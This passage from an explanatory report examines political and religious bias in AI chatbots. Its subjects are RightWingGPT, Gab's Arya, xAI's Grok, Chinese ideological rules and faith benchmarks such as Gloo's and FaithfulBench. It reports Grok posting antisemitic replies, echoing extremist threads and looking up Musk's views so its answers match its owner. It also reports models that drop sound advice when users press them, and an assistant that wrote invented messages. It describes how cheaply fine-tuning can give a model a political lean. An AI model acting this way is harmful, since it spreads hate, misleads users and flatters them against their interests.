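The accuracy argument covers only disputes in which the evidence clearly favours one side. No one has an agreed figure for how common these are, and any figure would depend on which questions are counted. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, sorts political prompts into types, including factual, loaded and normative, and applies a different standard of neutrality to each. For example, a model should correct a false premise in a loaded question but give a balanced answer to a normative one.

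On a rough count, climate change is the only one of the fifteen topics that Fulay and colleagues analysed where a main point of political dispute is a factual question scientists have settled, whether human activity is warming the planet. The others include gun control, immigration, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and most of them mix uncertain facts with questions of value. Economists can study how many jobs are lost when the minimum wage rises, but their estimates don't determine how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. Similarly, better evidence on whether executions deter murder would not settle whether a murderer deserves to die.

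Even claims that look checkable can leave room for judgement. In a sample of 100 posts from the Grok and Perplexity study, human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a good defence of a model that rejects a false claim about vaccines, but not of one that consistently favours one side on immigration. Following experts does not solve this problem, because their policy recommendations also depend on their values.

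### What each position predicts

The three positions lead to different expectations about evidence that researchers can collect.

| Position | Base models | Training for truthfulness alone | Other countries and languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text balance | Lean left before any post-training | Little political change | Lean varies with the text available in each language |
| Inevitability | Little or no lean | Shift to the left | Left lean wherever developers train for harmlessness and honesty |
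| Accuracy | Lean only where the model has learned facts that one side rejects | Shift against whichever side rejects settled facts, with no change on questions of value | Direction depends on which side rejects the evidence locally |

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that models favoured left-leaning parties in Germany. Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, found left-leaning proposals in over 80% of the policy recommendations that models wrote for the European Union. This left lean outside the United States fits both the inevitability argument and the explanation that models use a left-leaning body of text in every country, so it does not by itself decide between them.

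Differences between languages are more informative. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured how models judged the sentiment of text about politicians and found stronger political bias in English, Spanish and French than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. We would expect this kind of variation if the bias came from the training text, but it could also appear if developers did most of their preference tuning in English and its effects carried over unevenly to other languages. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare a base model with its tuned version in each language.

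## The argument for openly ideological models and how they are made

If every standard of harmlessness depends on someone's view about whose harm counts, a company might do better to state its view than to deny having one. This is the basic argument for declared-value models, whose makers announce the ideology or religion each model is meant to follow.

The argument starts from a premise that many researchers accept. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn as saying, "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences." If so, supporters argue, a company that calls its chatbot neutral is hiding the chatbot's outlook, perhaps even from itself. Users who know a model's outlook can allow for it, as readers of a partisan newspaper do. Supporters also argue that because no outlook suits everyone, people should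 be able to choose among many models instead of the handful that large companies offer.

Andrew Torba, who runs the social network Gab, was early to call for a Christian AI to counter what he saw as OpenAI's "woke" point of view. The writer Tim Boucher called Torba's post a "monstrosity" but liked the idea of people fine-tuning open-source models for nearly every purpose, so the appeal isn't confined to the right. But Boucher seems to want a variety of models, while Torba, in *Parallel Polis Podcast*, talks about an independent society outside the control of "corrupt institutions". People in that society would have little reason to use chatbots made by outsiders.

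The claim that no model is perfectly neutral is easier to defend than the conclusion that models should be openly ideological, because some models may be much closer to neutral than others. A model that writes equally good speeches for both sides of a debate reflects the value of fairness without taking a side. A declared ideology also has to be specific to be useful. A user can't tell from the label "conservative" what a model will favour on tariffs or foreign wars, because conservatives disagree about both.

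### RightWingGPT and the price of a political lean

In February 2023, David Rozado showed how cheaply someone could reverse a chatbot's politics. He made RightWingGPT by training a Davinci model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, a close relative of ChatGPT, to favour the traditional family, Christian morality, low taxes and light regulation. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his description of the project.

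Rozado used supervised fine-tuning, which was also the first step in training InstructGPT, with conservative replies as the example answers. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, he selected these by hand, partly from views common among Republican voters and partly from thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. He then had another OpenAI model reword the prompts and answers, bringing the collection to 5,282 pairs. Computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300.

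OpenAI had used more than twice as many prompts as Rozado for the same step of InstructGPT, and companies now pay far more than $300 for preference data. But Rozado's figure leaves out the pretraining, which OpenAI had already paid for, and his own work in choosing the answers. He changed the politics of an existing model, which is far cheaper than building one.

RightWingGPT needed no raters or reward model. According to Rozado's brief for the Manhattan Institute, a few thousand example answers were enough to make it answer political questions consistently from the right. Company staff could likewise give a chatbot a political lean through example answers alone, deliberately or not. This makes one part of the design version of the critics' case more plausible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff did so.

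Preference data can also make a model ideological. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda studied how the choice of data changes a model's economic and political biases. They took open models from Meta and the French company Mistral and trained them on questions that each had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, towards one side and away from the other. The ideology the researchers had chosen, rather than a rater, determined the preferred answer in every pair. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) explains that they used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments without reworking the whole model.

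### Gab's Arya

Gab promotes its chatbot, Arya, for its politics. After Grok posted antisemitic messages by mistake in July 2025, Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, celebrated in a promotional email to Gab's users. He boasted that only Arya reliably landed in the right-wing part of the political compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, quotes the email. Torba also has religious aims and presents his work as a fight for "Christian technology". Gab decides what counts as Christian or conservative in Arya's answers.

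Gab's advertising makes clear that Arya is not neutral, so Gab meets the simplest standard of honesty. But Blue Square Alliance found no public information on how Gab had trained, fine-tuned or moderated the model. Arya's replies on X often included inflammatory and antisemitic content, and the group inferred that Gab had either left out the usual safeguards or overridden them with instructions. This is an opponent's inference from the model's output, which is consistent with either explanation.

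Users also learn less from Torba's label than they might expect. A conservative might want a chatbot that argues well for lower taxes and against abortion, but not one that repeats conspiracy theories about Jews. "Right-wing" on a questionnaire could describe either. A useful declaration would have to cover how the model handles facts as well as which policies it favours.

### Grok and the claim to seek the truth

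Grok is different because its maker denies that it has an ideology. xAI, now part of SpaceX, says Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* quotes Musk as wanting the company to have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". Yet xAI has repeatedly adjusted Grok in a conservative direction, sometimes within days of a complaint from Musk.

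xAI's instructions to its "tutors", the company's name for its raters, are the nearest thing on the right to the slanted guidelines that critics suspect at OpenAI. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told tutors to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", as Musk Watch recounts. Built In, citing the same outlet, adds that the company instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

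xAI could defend these instructions as a correction for a left lean that Grok had picked up from the internet. But neither account mentions a matching instruction to look for right-wing clichés. A guideline that names only one side's faults keeps pushing a model away from that side after the faults have gone, because nothing in it tells raters when to stop.

In June 2025 Musk also asked X users for training material, inviting them to post "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Anyone training a model on these replies would first have to remove the falsehoods, which would require someone to decide which claims are true.

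### Changing Grok through its system prompt

A developer can change a model's behavior faster through its system prompt than through training, and xAI has often done so. In February 2025 users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

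Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Because the instructions were public, users could compare them with Grok's new answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported their complaints within days.

The New York Times then tested the prompts' effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved left, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses,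 which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

The comparison suggests that most of the slant on X came from the prompts. It also shows how imprecise prompts are, since the updates moved a third of the answers in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted. A prompt is easy to write and takes effect at once, but the model has to apply a general phrase like "politically incorrect" to each new question, and the prompt's author can't predict every result.

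Some changes followed Musk's wishes more closely. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". His disagreement was enough to change the answer for all users. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his.

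### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X. It claimed that people with Jewish surnames were often involved in "anti-white" activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and apologised later that week.

The company traced the posts to a code update from the night before, which had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. xAI tested Grok with different parts of the instructions removed and identified three that it held responsible, which are reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it answered, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the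 exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

On this account, xAI asked only for an entertaining chatbot that could be offensive, and the antisemitism came from some X users. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Grok went so far. On his blog, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had left Grok with weaker limits than its rivals. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories, and that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Grok's training may therefore be why its posts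 were so extreme, even if the prompt probably explains when they appeared.

The episode also showed that xAI's published prompts were incomplete. Willison first guessed that the published line about politically incorrect claims had caused the trouble. He later pointed out that the sentence xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend, was not in the prompts it had published. xAI withdrew the permission to make politically incorrect claims during the scandal and restored it on 15 July.

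Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, abortion or immigration. The Decoder noted that its official prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model had no opinions as an AI but could identify xAI as its developer, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said in order to match their views. xAI added an instruction that responses must come from "independent analysis". If xAI's explanation is correct, a chatbot can adopt its owner's politics just by identifying the owner, without anyone at the company specifying them.

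### Grok in late 2026

The latest evidence concerns the sources Grok retrieves before it answers. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, and it usually named the Republican. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

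Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers removed web access. Its recommendations seem to depend heavily on the search. The result doesn't show whether the search tool favours conservative pages or whether Grok searches for them. Testing Grok with a fixed, balanced set of pages would help to separate the two explanations. Selecting pages through search is a kind of source filtering that happens with every question. It leaves no trace in the training data, though users can sometimes see which pages an answer cites.

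Grok's instructions are still only partly visible. The Convovo researchers noticed extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of its requests. xAI lists a public collection of Grok prompts, yet Willison wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Willison considered xAI's collection too incomplete or outdated to count.

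xAI has also written prompts that it didn't intend to share. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes one for a character whose job was to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. And prompts are only one layer. On whether conversations with users feed into training, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found that the company provides some related information but doesn't directly answer the question.

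### China's core socialist values

In China, the government chooses the ideology and every public chatbot has to follow it. Its rules for generative AI, among the first in the world, require services to adhere to the "core values of socialism", as Euronews (2024) reports. These values officially include democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. The terms are broad, so their meaning for a chatbot depends on the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator.

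In 2024 China's regulator required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies to submit their models for review, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The regulator tested the models by asking them questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Companies also had to remove problematic material from their training data and keep databases of thousands of sensitive keywords, updated weekly, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

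Under a set of Chinese safety requirements, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, companies are expected to prepare a keyword library, a bank of questions for testing what a model generates, and another for testing when it refuses to answer. Refusals are important because declining to answer is the safest response on some subjects. Under these rules, China's most popular chatbots have declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A user who gets a refusal can at least tell that the subject is restricted, which is harder to notice when a model answers fluently but leaves something out.

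One Chinese model takes source filtering much further. A research institute that reports to the regulator built it around Xi's political philosophy and other material in line with the government's official position, according to The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*. Developers who want a model to follow an ideology usually have to train it away from views it has learned. A model built mainly from approved texts would start with fewer of those views, but it would also be less able to answer questions on topics the texts omit.

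A study published in Nature in May 2026 found that American models are vulnerable to government influence through training text in other languages. Fortune (2026) reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. A single pair of answers might also reflect ordinary differences in how people use the word, but if the wider finding holds, a government that controls text can influence a foreign model's politics without controlling its developer.

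### Whether users can check what they are told

People who argue for ideological models want developers to be honest about a model's ideology and users to have a choice of models, but one is possible without the other. China's government is open about the ideology it requires but doesn't let companies offer the public an alternative. Grok's users can switch to another chatbot, but xAI tells them that Grok is neutral.

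| Model | Outlook its maker states | Who decides what that means | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RightWingGPT | Right-wing | Rozado | His account of the views and sources he used |
| Arya | Right-wing and Christian | Gab, led by Torba | Gab's statements and Arya's answers |
| Grok | Neutral and truth-seeking | xAI staff and Musk | Some system prompts, cited pages and answers |
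| Chinese chatbots | Core socialist values | The internet regulator, with companies applying its rules | The written requirements, answers and refusals |

Rozado's small experiment is the best documented of the four, though it was never a rival to ChatGPT. With the other three, users mostly have to infer the model's values from its answers, as they do with chatbots whose makers claim no ideology. A maker could be more open with little effort by publishing its example answers, rater guidelines and full system prompts along with the ideological label.

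### Whether ideological models deepen division

Opponents worry that if conservatives and progressives each consult a chatbot that shares their assumptions, they will have fewer facts in common. People already choose newspapers this way, but a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and tailor its argument to the reader. Rozado himself discussed polarisation as an implication of the technology in the brief that presented RightWingGPT.

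Supporters can reply that the division already exists. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT is biased may ignore it even when it is right, but might accept the same correction from a model on his own side. Grok offers some support for this, since it comes from a company that conservatives have reason to trust, yet rates Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Several openly ideological models would also let people look up the other side's best arguments, but only if they consult more than one, which someone who shares Torba's wish for a separate society seems unlikely to do.

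Little is known about who uses these models. In February 2026, 8% of American adults said they had ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Grok's share was 10% among people aged 30 to 49 and 3% among those 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) puts it at 11% among men and 4% among women. Breakdowns by age and sex can't show whether conservatives are choosing Grok for its politics. Some users may have found it on X, and others may read its replies beneath posts there without choosing to use it.

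Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that only 8% of Americans had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. This limits the harm that partisan chatbots can have done so far, although people who never ask about an election may still absorb a model's slant on crime or taxes.

The most encouraging evidence is Burn-Murdoch's finding that Grok, like its rivals, moved people away from extreme positions. If other models do the same, chatbots with different politics could leave their users' views closer together than before. But the finding about mainstream chatbots may not apply to Torba's. Grok's maker at least aims for accuracy and apologised when the model praised Hitler, whereas Torba used the occasion to advertise and is trying to build a separate society.

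## The argument for religious models and how they are judged

Gab describes its Arya chatbot as Christian, but its objections to other chatbots are largely political. Many religious critics object instead that mainstream assistants hardly mention faith. Someone who asks how to forgive a friend will usually hear about journaling, therapy and taking time. That advice doesn't attack religion, but the critics worry that a person who receives hundreds of such answers will infer from the omission that prayer, repentance and clergy have little to offer, and so absorb a secular outlook.

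Gloo, a Colorado company that sells technology to churches and ministries, has turned this worry into a general claim about AI. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment is a problem of "formation" as well as safety. In Christian usage, formation is the gradual shaping of a person's desires and habits by repeated practices, stories and authorities. Because formation is cumulative, each of a model's answers could pass a safety test for harmful content while the answers together change how the user thinks about virtue or purpose. Skytland and colleagues call the outlook they find in current models "Procedural Secularism". It avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy and well-being first, and relies on the language of therapy or broad consensus.

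This argument makes claims about models' answers and about how those answers affect people's beliefs. Gloo has measured the answers but not whether they change anyone's beliefs, as Skytland and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring that would require following users over months or years.

### Gloo's Christian benchmark

Gloo's Flourishing AI Christian benchmark has 807 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life, which Gloo took from Harvard research on well-being. A general version uses the same questions and scoring method but judges the answers by a pluralistic standard. The difference between a model's two scores measures how much its score drops when a Christian standard replaces the pluralistic one.

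About 43% of the questions have a correct answer. For the others, AI judges use a rubric to assess whether the moral framing fits a Christian account of flourishing. They also give credit for bringing one dimension into an answer about another, such as mentioning stewardship in an answer about debt. Nick Skytland, who leads Gloo's AI research, gave a similar example in Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values*, saying that models tend to advise people to save money or maximise profit, while many churches also teach generosity. Gloo combines scores with a geometric mean, so one weak area lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A model with 75 in six dimensions and 20 in Faith would get about 62 instead of 67.

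The judges are two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which Gloo instructs to act as a Christian expert in each dimension. A panel of human experts in fields including theology, psychology and ethics reviewed the questions and found too many factual ones, especially for Faith and Character, and Gloo cut the set from 1,229 to 807. But the panel did not grade the models' answers, and Gloo lists bringing theologians and pastors into the scoring as future work.

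In December 2025 Gloo compared 20 models. They averaged 78 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one, and every model scored between 10 and 22 points lower on the Christian version.

| Dimension | Points lost | Average on Christian version | Average on general version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
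| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Some of this drop follows directly from the rubric. In one of Gloo's examples, a user asks how to forgive a friend who hurt them. The low-scoring reply presents forgiveness as good for the user's own healing, while the high-scoring one cites Ephesians and suggests praying and talking to a pastor. The user never says they are Christian, and a Hindu or an atheist might find the second reply presumptuous. The scores are good evidence that default answers are not distinctively Christian. A benchmark built on Hindu or humanist ideas would probably produce a similar drop.

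### Why a Chinese model came first

Qwen3 235B Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led the first ranking with 70 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.1 followed with 68, xAI's two Grok models scored 63, and Anthropic's Claude models scored between 60 and 63. Alibaba has to follow China's rules on core socialist values, and nothing suggests that it was trying to build a Christian model. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what a model's maker believes or intended.

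General ability explains part of the result. Qwen3 scored 83 on the general version, so it still came first despite losing 13 points. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B lost only 10 points but finished last, with 41.

Qwen3's lead did not last either. Gloo's (2026) June report on 36 models ranked GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 first, with 78 points each. Qwen3's score had fallen because, according to Gloo, its answers had drifted from a Christian framing to a more pluralistic one. GPT-OSS 120B had improved, with scores for some answers about faith rising from 0 to the 70s and 80s. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their published files do not change by themselves. Unless Gloo tested different versions, the changes probably came from how it ran the models, chance variation in their answers, or the judges.

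There is other evidence that the measurement shifted. The judges treated 39% of GPT-OSS's answers from other dimensions as relevant to Faith in June, up from 24% in December, and Gloo says it is unsure why. GPT-5.2 rose 12 points from its December score of 66, which Gloo does not explain. A two-point lead in December therefore means very little. The gap in Faith is much more reliable, since it was still 30 points in June with a largely different set of models.

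Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells its own models. When it launched the benchmark, Gloo (2025) said that these models, trained on "Christian worldview data", beat others by more than 30 points in Faith. Gloo wrote the rubric and has not released the full question set, so outsiders cannot tell whether its models give better Christian counsel or have mainly learned the vocabulary that the judges reward.

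### What people expected and what models did

The AllFaith study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler test, whether a model mentions religion at all. Its researchers come mainly from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. They put 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty to 27 models, and an AI judge checked the answers for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders. They also asked 1,125 US adults to rate ten questions each on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion.

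Models mentioned religion less often than respondents expected, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*. On grief and loss, respondents expected it 59% of the time and models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethical questions, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to friends.

These gaps don't measure how often chatbots disappoint people in ordinary use. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions, most from real ChatGPT conversations they had already filtered for ones where religion seemed relevant, and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", without mentioning AI, and someone might expect a friend to bring up God but not want a chatbot to do it. The average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale,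 where 3 was labelled "Maybe".

Some individual cases are also debatable. The researchers present a plain answer to "How old is the universe?" as an omission because it leaves out creation narratives. An answer about coping with past mistakes scored zero even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

A less publicised result is more persuasive because it does not depend on choosing the worst 150 questions. Across all 343, people's expectations and the models' behaviour were only weakly correlated, at 0.257. The models brought up religion sparingly, and their use of it poorly matched where people most expected it. Even non-religious respondents gave these questions moderate ratings.

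The consortium's work on religious conversion, including its companion paper *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), complicates the idea of a secular bias. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly every model was biased towards Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses when users asked about changing faith. Axios adds that models were also biased against atheism and agnosticism, which would be unexpected if they were simply promoting unbelief. The models seem to leave religion out unless someone raises it, and then to favour some religions over others.

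### Whether models lack the knowledge or do not use it

Gloo left open whether an instruction to answer from a Christian perspective would close its gap. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. Five models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user's faith, with one line saying that the user was a practising believer, and with a page of guidance from the tradition. The user then pressed for the answer they wanted. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (goes against the tradition) to +1 (a wise companion in that tradition would endorse it).

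| Tradition | Faith not stated | Faith stated in one line | One-page guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| Protestantism | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |

The models evidently contained a good deal of information about these religions but did not apply it until they were told whom they were advising. This weakens the case for separate religious models, since a believer can get much of the benefit by typing a sentence. The version of Qwen3 235B in this test came last under all three conditions, despite its success on Gloo's benchmark.

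Stating the user's faith did less to make a model hold its position. In one case, the user must help decide whether a dying father should have medical assistance in dying. GPT-5.6 Terra, told that the user was Catholic, explained why the Church cannot approve and described palliative care as the faithful alternative. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it agreed and said that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry "very great weight", and its score fell from +1 to −1.

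The judges apply the tradition's texts, not the user's own version of the faith, so a model loses points for doing what a believer has asked. Not everyone would call that a failure. A priest might want an adviser that keeps to those texts when pressed, but an adult who wants to hear another point of view might not.

Kadous and colleagues trace the default to secular counselling, which treats personal autonomy as the highest good and guilt as something to relieve. They suggest that models learn this view from their training text and that tuning for helpfulness then reinforces it. The explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading a sample of poor answers and did not compare models before and after tuning, so their results cannot show where the default began.

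### How builders make a religious assistant

The cheapest method is prompting, for example by putting religious instructions in the system prompt. With retrieval, software also searches an approved collection for passages related to the question, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. Neither method changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning does change them, but it counts as preference tuning only if the training uses judgements of which answers are better.

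Magisterium AI, the best-known Catholic assistant, uses retrieval. Matthew Harvey Sanders's company Longbeard launched it in 2023 after noticing that Catholics were asking ChatGPT about doctrine. *Catholic chat bot*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, describes its library as having more than 5,700 documents of official teaching and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the library had reached 27,000 documents and Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users.

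Such a library is far too small to teach a modern chatbot to write, so the underlying language model was almost certainly trained on much more than Catholic text. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025) calls the product a "compound AI system", meaning it combines several AI technologies with the database. Longbeard has also planned a specialised language model called Ephrem. Although the library is approved, Religion News Service objects that Magisterium AI does not always give correct Church teaching.

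The Qatari platform Fanar began with a similar design for Islamic questions. It divided curated Islamic texts into short passages, retrieved up to twenty that resembled the question and had the model answer from them (*Fanar*, 2025). Its successor, described in *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026), uses a classifier to sort questions into nine types and send each to a suitable tool. A request for a Quranic verse goes to a database that returns the exact wording, because a language model might misquote it. Questions about inheritance or zakat, the obligatory alms, go to calculators with fixed rules. The classifier chose the right type for 90.1% of 700 test questions.

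Another Islamic assistant, Ansari, puts retrieval and religious prompting on top of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, so comparing the two directly measures what such a layer adds. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), an earlier test of counsel to Muslims on the same −1 to +1 scale, gave Ansari +0.48 and plain Gemini −0.26 when neither was told the user's faith. But with a one-page guide in the prompt, Gemini scored +0.70 and Ansari +0.66.

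Retrieval sometimes made Ansari's advice worse. In one case, a user wanted to reconcile two brothers by inventing kind words that neither had said. Ansari found a genuine Islamic allowance for well-meant lies between people in conflict, misapplied it and wrote the messages. Gemini, following the guide, refused and offered truthful messages instead.

Ansari also inherited a tendency to give way when users insisted. Its score fell by 0.60 under this pressure, almost exactly as much as Gemini's. A religious layer can change a model's information and how its answers are framed without changing behavior learned in the original training. Prompting could correct this tendency, however. Adding one instruction not to withdraw sound advice under pressure raised Ansari's overall score to +0.84.

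| Method | What the builder changes | Example | Preference tuning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Instructions | One-page guide for Gemini | No |
| Retrieval | Texts the model reads before answering | Magisterium AI, Fanar-Sadiq, Ansari | No |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Weights | First stage of an experiment on Gemma | No |
| DPO on better and worse answers | Weights | Second stage of that experiment | Yes |

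Kadous and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers first trained Gemma, an open model from Google, to answer as if it had the religious guide in its prompt, using only examples that a judge approved, and then applied DPO. On AllFaith questions, the share of answers with meaningful religious content rose from 1% to 27% after the first stage and to 30% after the second, so most of the change came before preference tuning. Training also had an advantage over putting the guide in the prompt, where it lost influence as more text separated it from the user's question.

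Gloo has not said which of these methods it used for its own models. It describes them as trained on Christian data, but its December test also included a DeepSeek model with Gloo "guardrails", and adding those may not have involved any retraining.

### Who settles a disagreement within a faith

Anyone building a model to give Christian or Islamic answers soon faces questions on which believers disagree. Gloo avoids most of these by basing its benchmark on the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. The benchmark leaves out disputes over the sacraments, church government and the end times, as well as partisan politics and culture-war issues. Its scores therefore don't measure whether a model sides with conservative or progressive Christians on abortion or immigration.

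Kadous and colleagues tried to cover several Protestant denominations with one guide and found that it did not work. Average scores ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 on Methodist ones, so the test partly measured which denomination the guide resembled. They then had AI models answer 50 everyday pastoral questions seven times, each time using only one denomination's authoritative texts. The practical advice was the same on 78% of the questions and differed in substance on 16%, mainly on the use of force, oaths, rules about the body and the calendar, and money and household matters.

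The published test uses only questions on which the denominations agreed, and its guide refers believers to their own church for the rest. The benchmark also leaves disputed Jewish questions to the user's rabbi. This policy is sensible, but it makes the Protestant score an upper limit, because a model could do well on the shared questions and still give a Mennonite, whose church rejects violence, a Baptist's answer about military service. The same family of AI models also wrote and compared all the answers, so people from those churches need to check the 78% figure.

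Catholicism has a central teaching authority, but retrieving its current teaching can still be difficult because Church documents differ in weight and later ones can change earlier teaching. The Catechism accepted the death penalty in rare cases until Pope Francis revised it in 2018, so a search that returns the older text would support an outdated answer. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a priest, Fr. Ang, named ranking sources by date and authority as one of the challenges facing Magisterium AI. Until developers solve this problem, which teaching a user sees will depend partly on the search software.

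Islamic assistants have to deal with several recognised schools of law. Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator follows Sunni rules and shows separate results where the schools disagree, for example one for the Hanafi school and one for the majority view. This works well when a few known rules each produce a definite share of an estate. It is harder with open-ended advice, where a model may give one school's answer without identifying it as such. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give rulings specific to a school and decline to answer when they should, and found that all the models did worse in Arabic.

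The choice of sources can also determine which side of a religious dispute an assistant takes. *FARSIQA* (2025) describes a Persian-language assistant whose sources include the websites of the Shia clerics Naser Makarem Shirazi and Mohammad-Taqi Bahjat. This assistant and Fanar-Sadiq could give different shares for the same inheritance question, with each answer correct according to the authorities that the assistant's builders chose.

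## Neutral models in government rules, company targets and unfiltered releases

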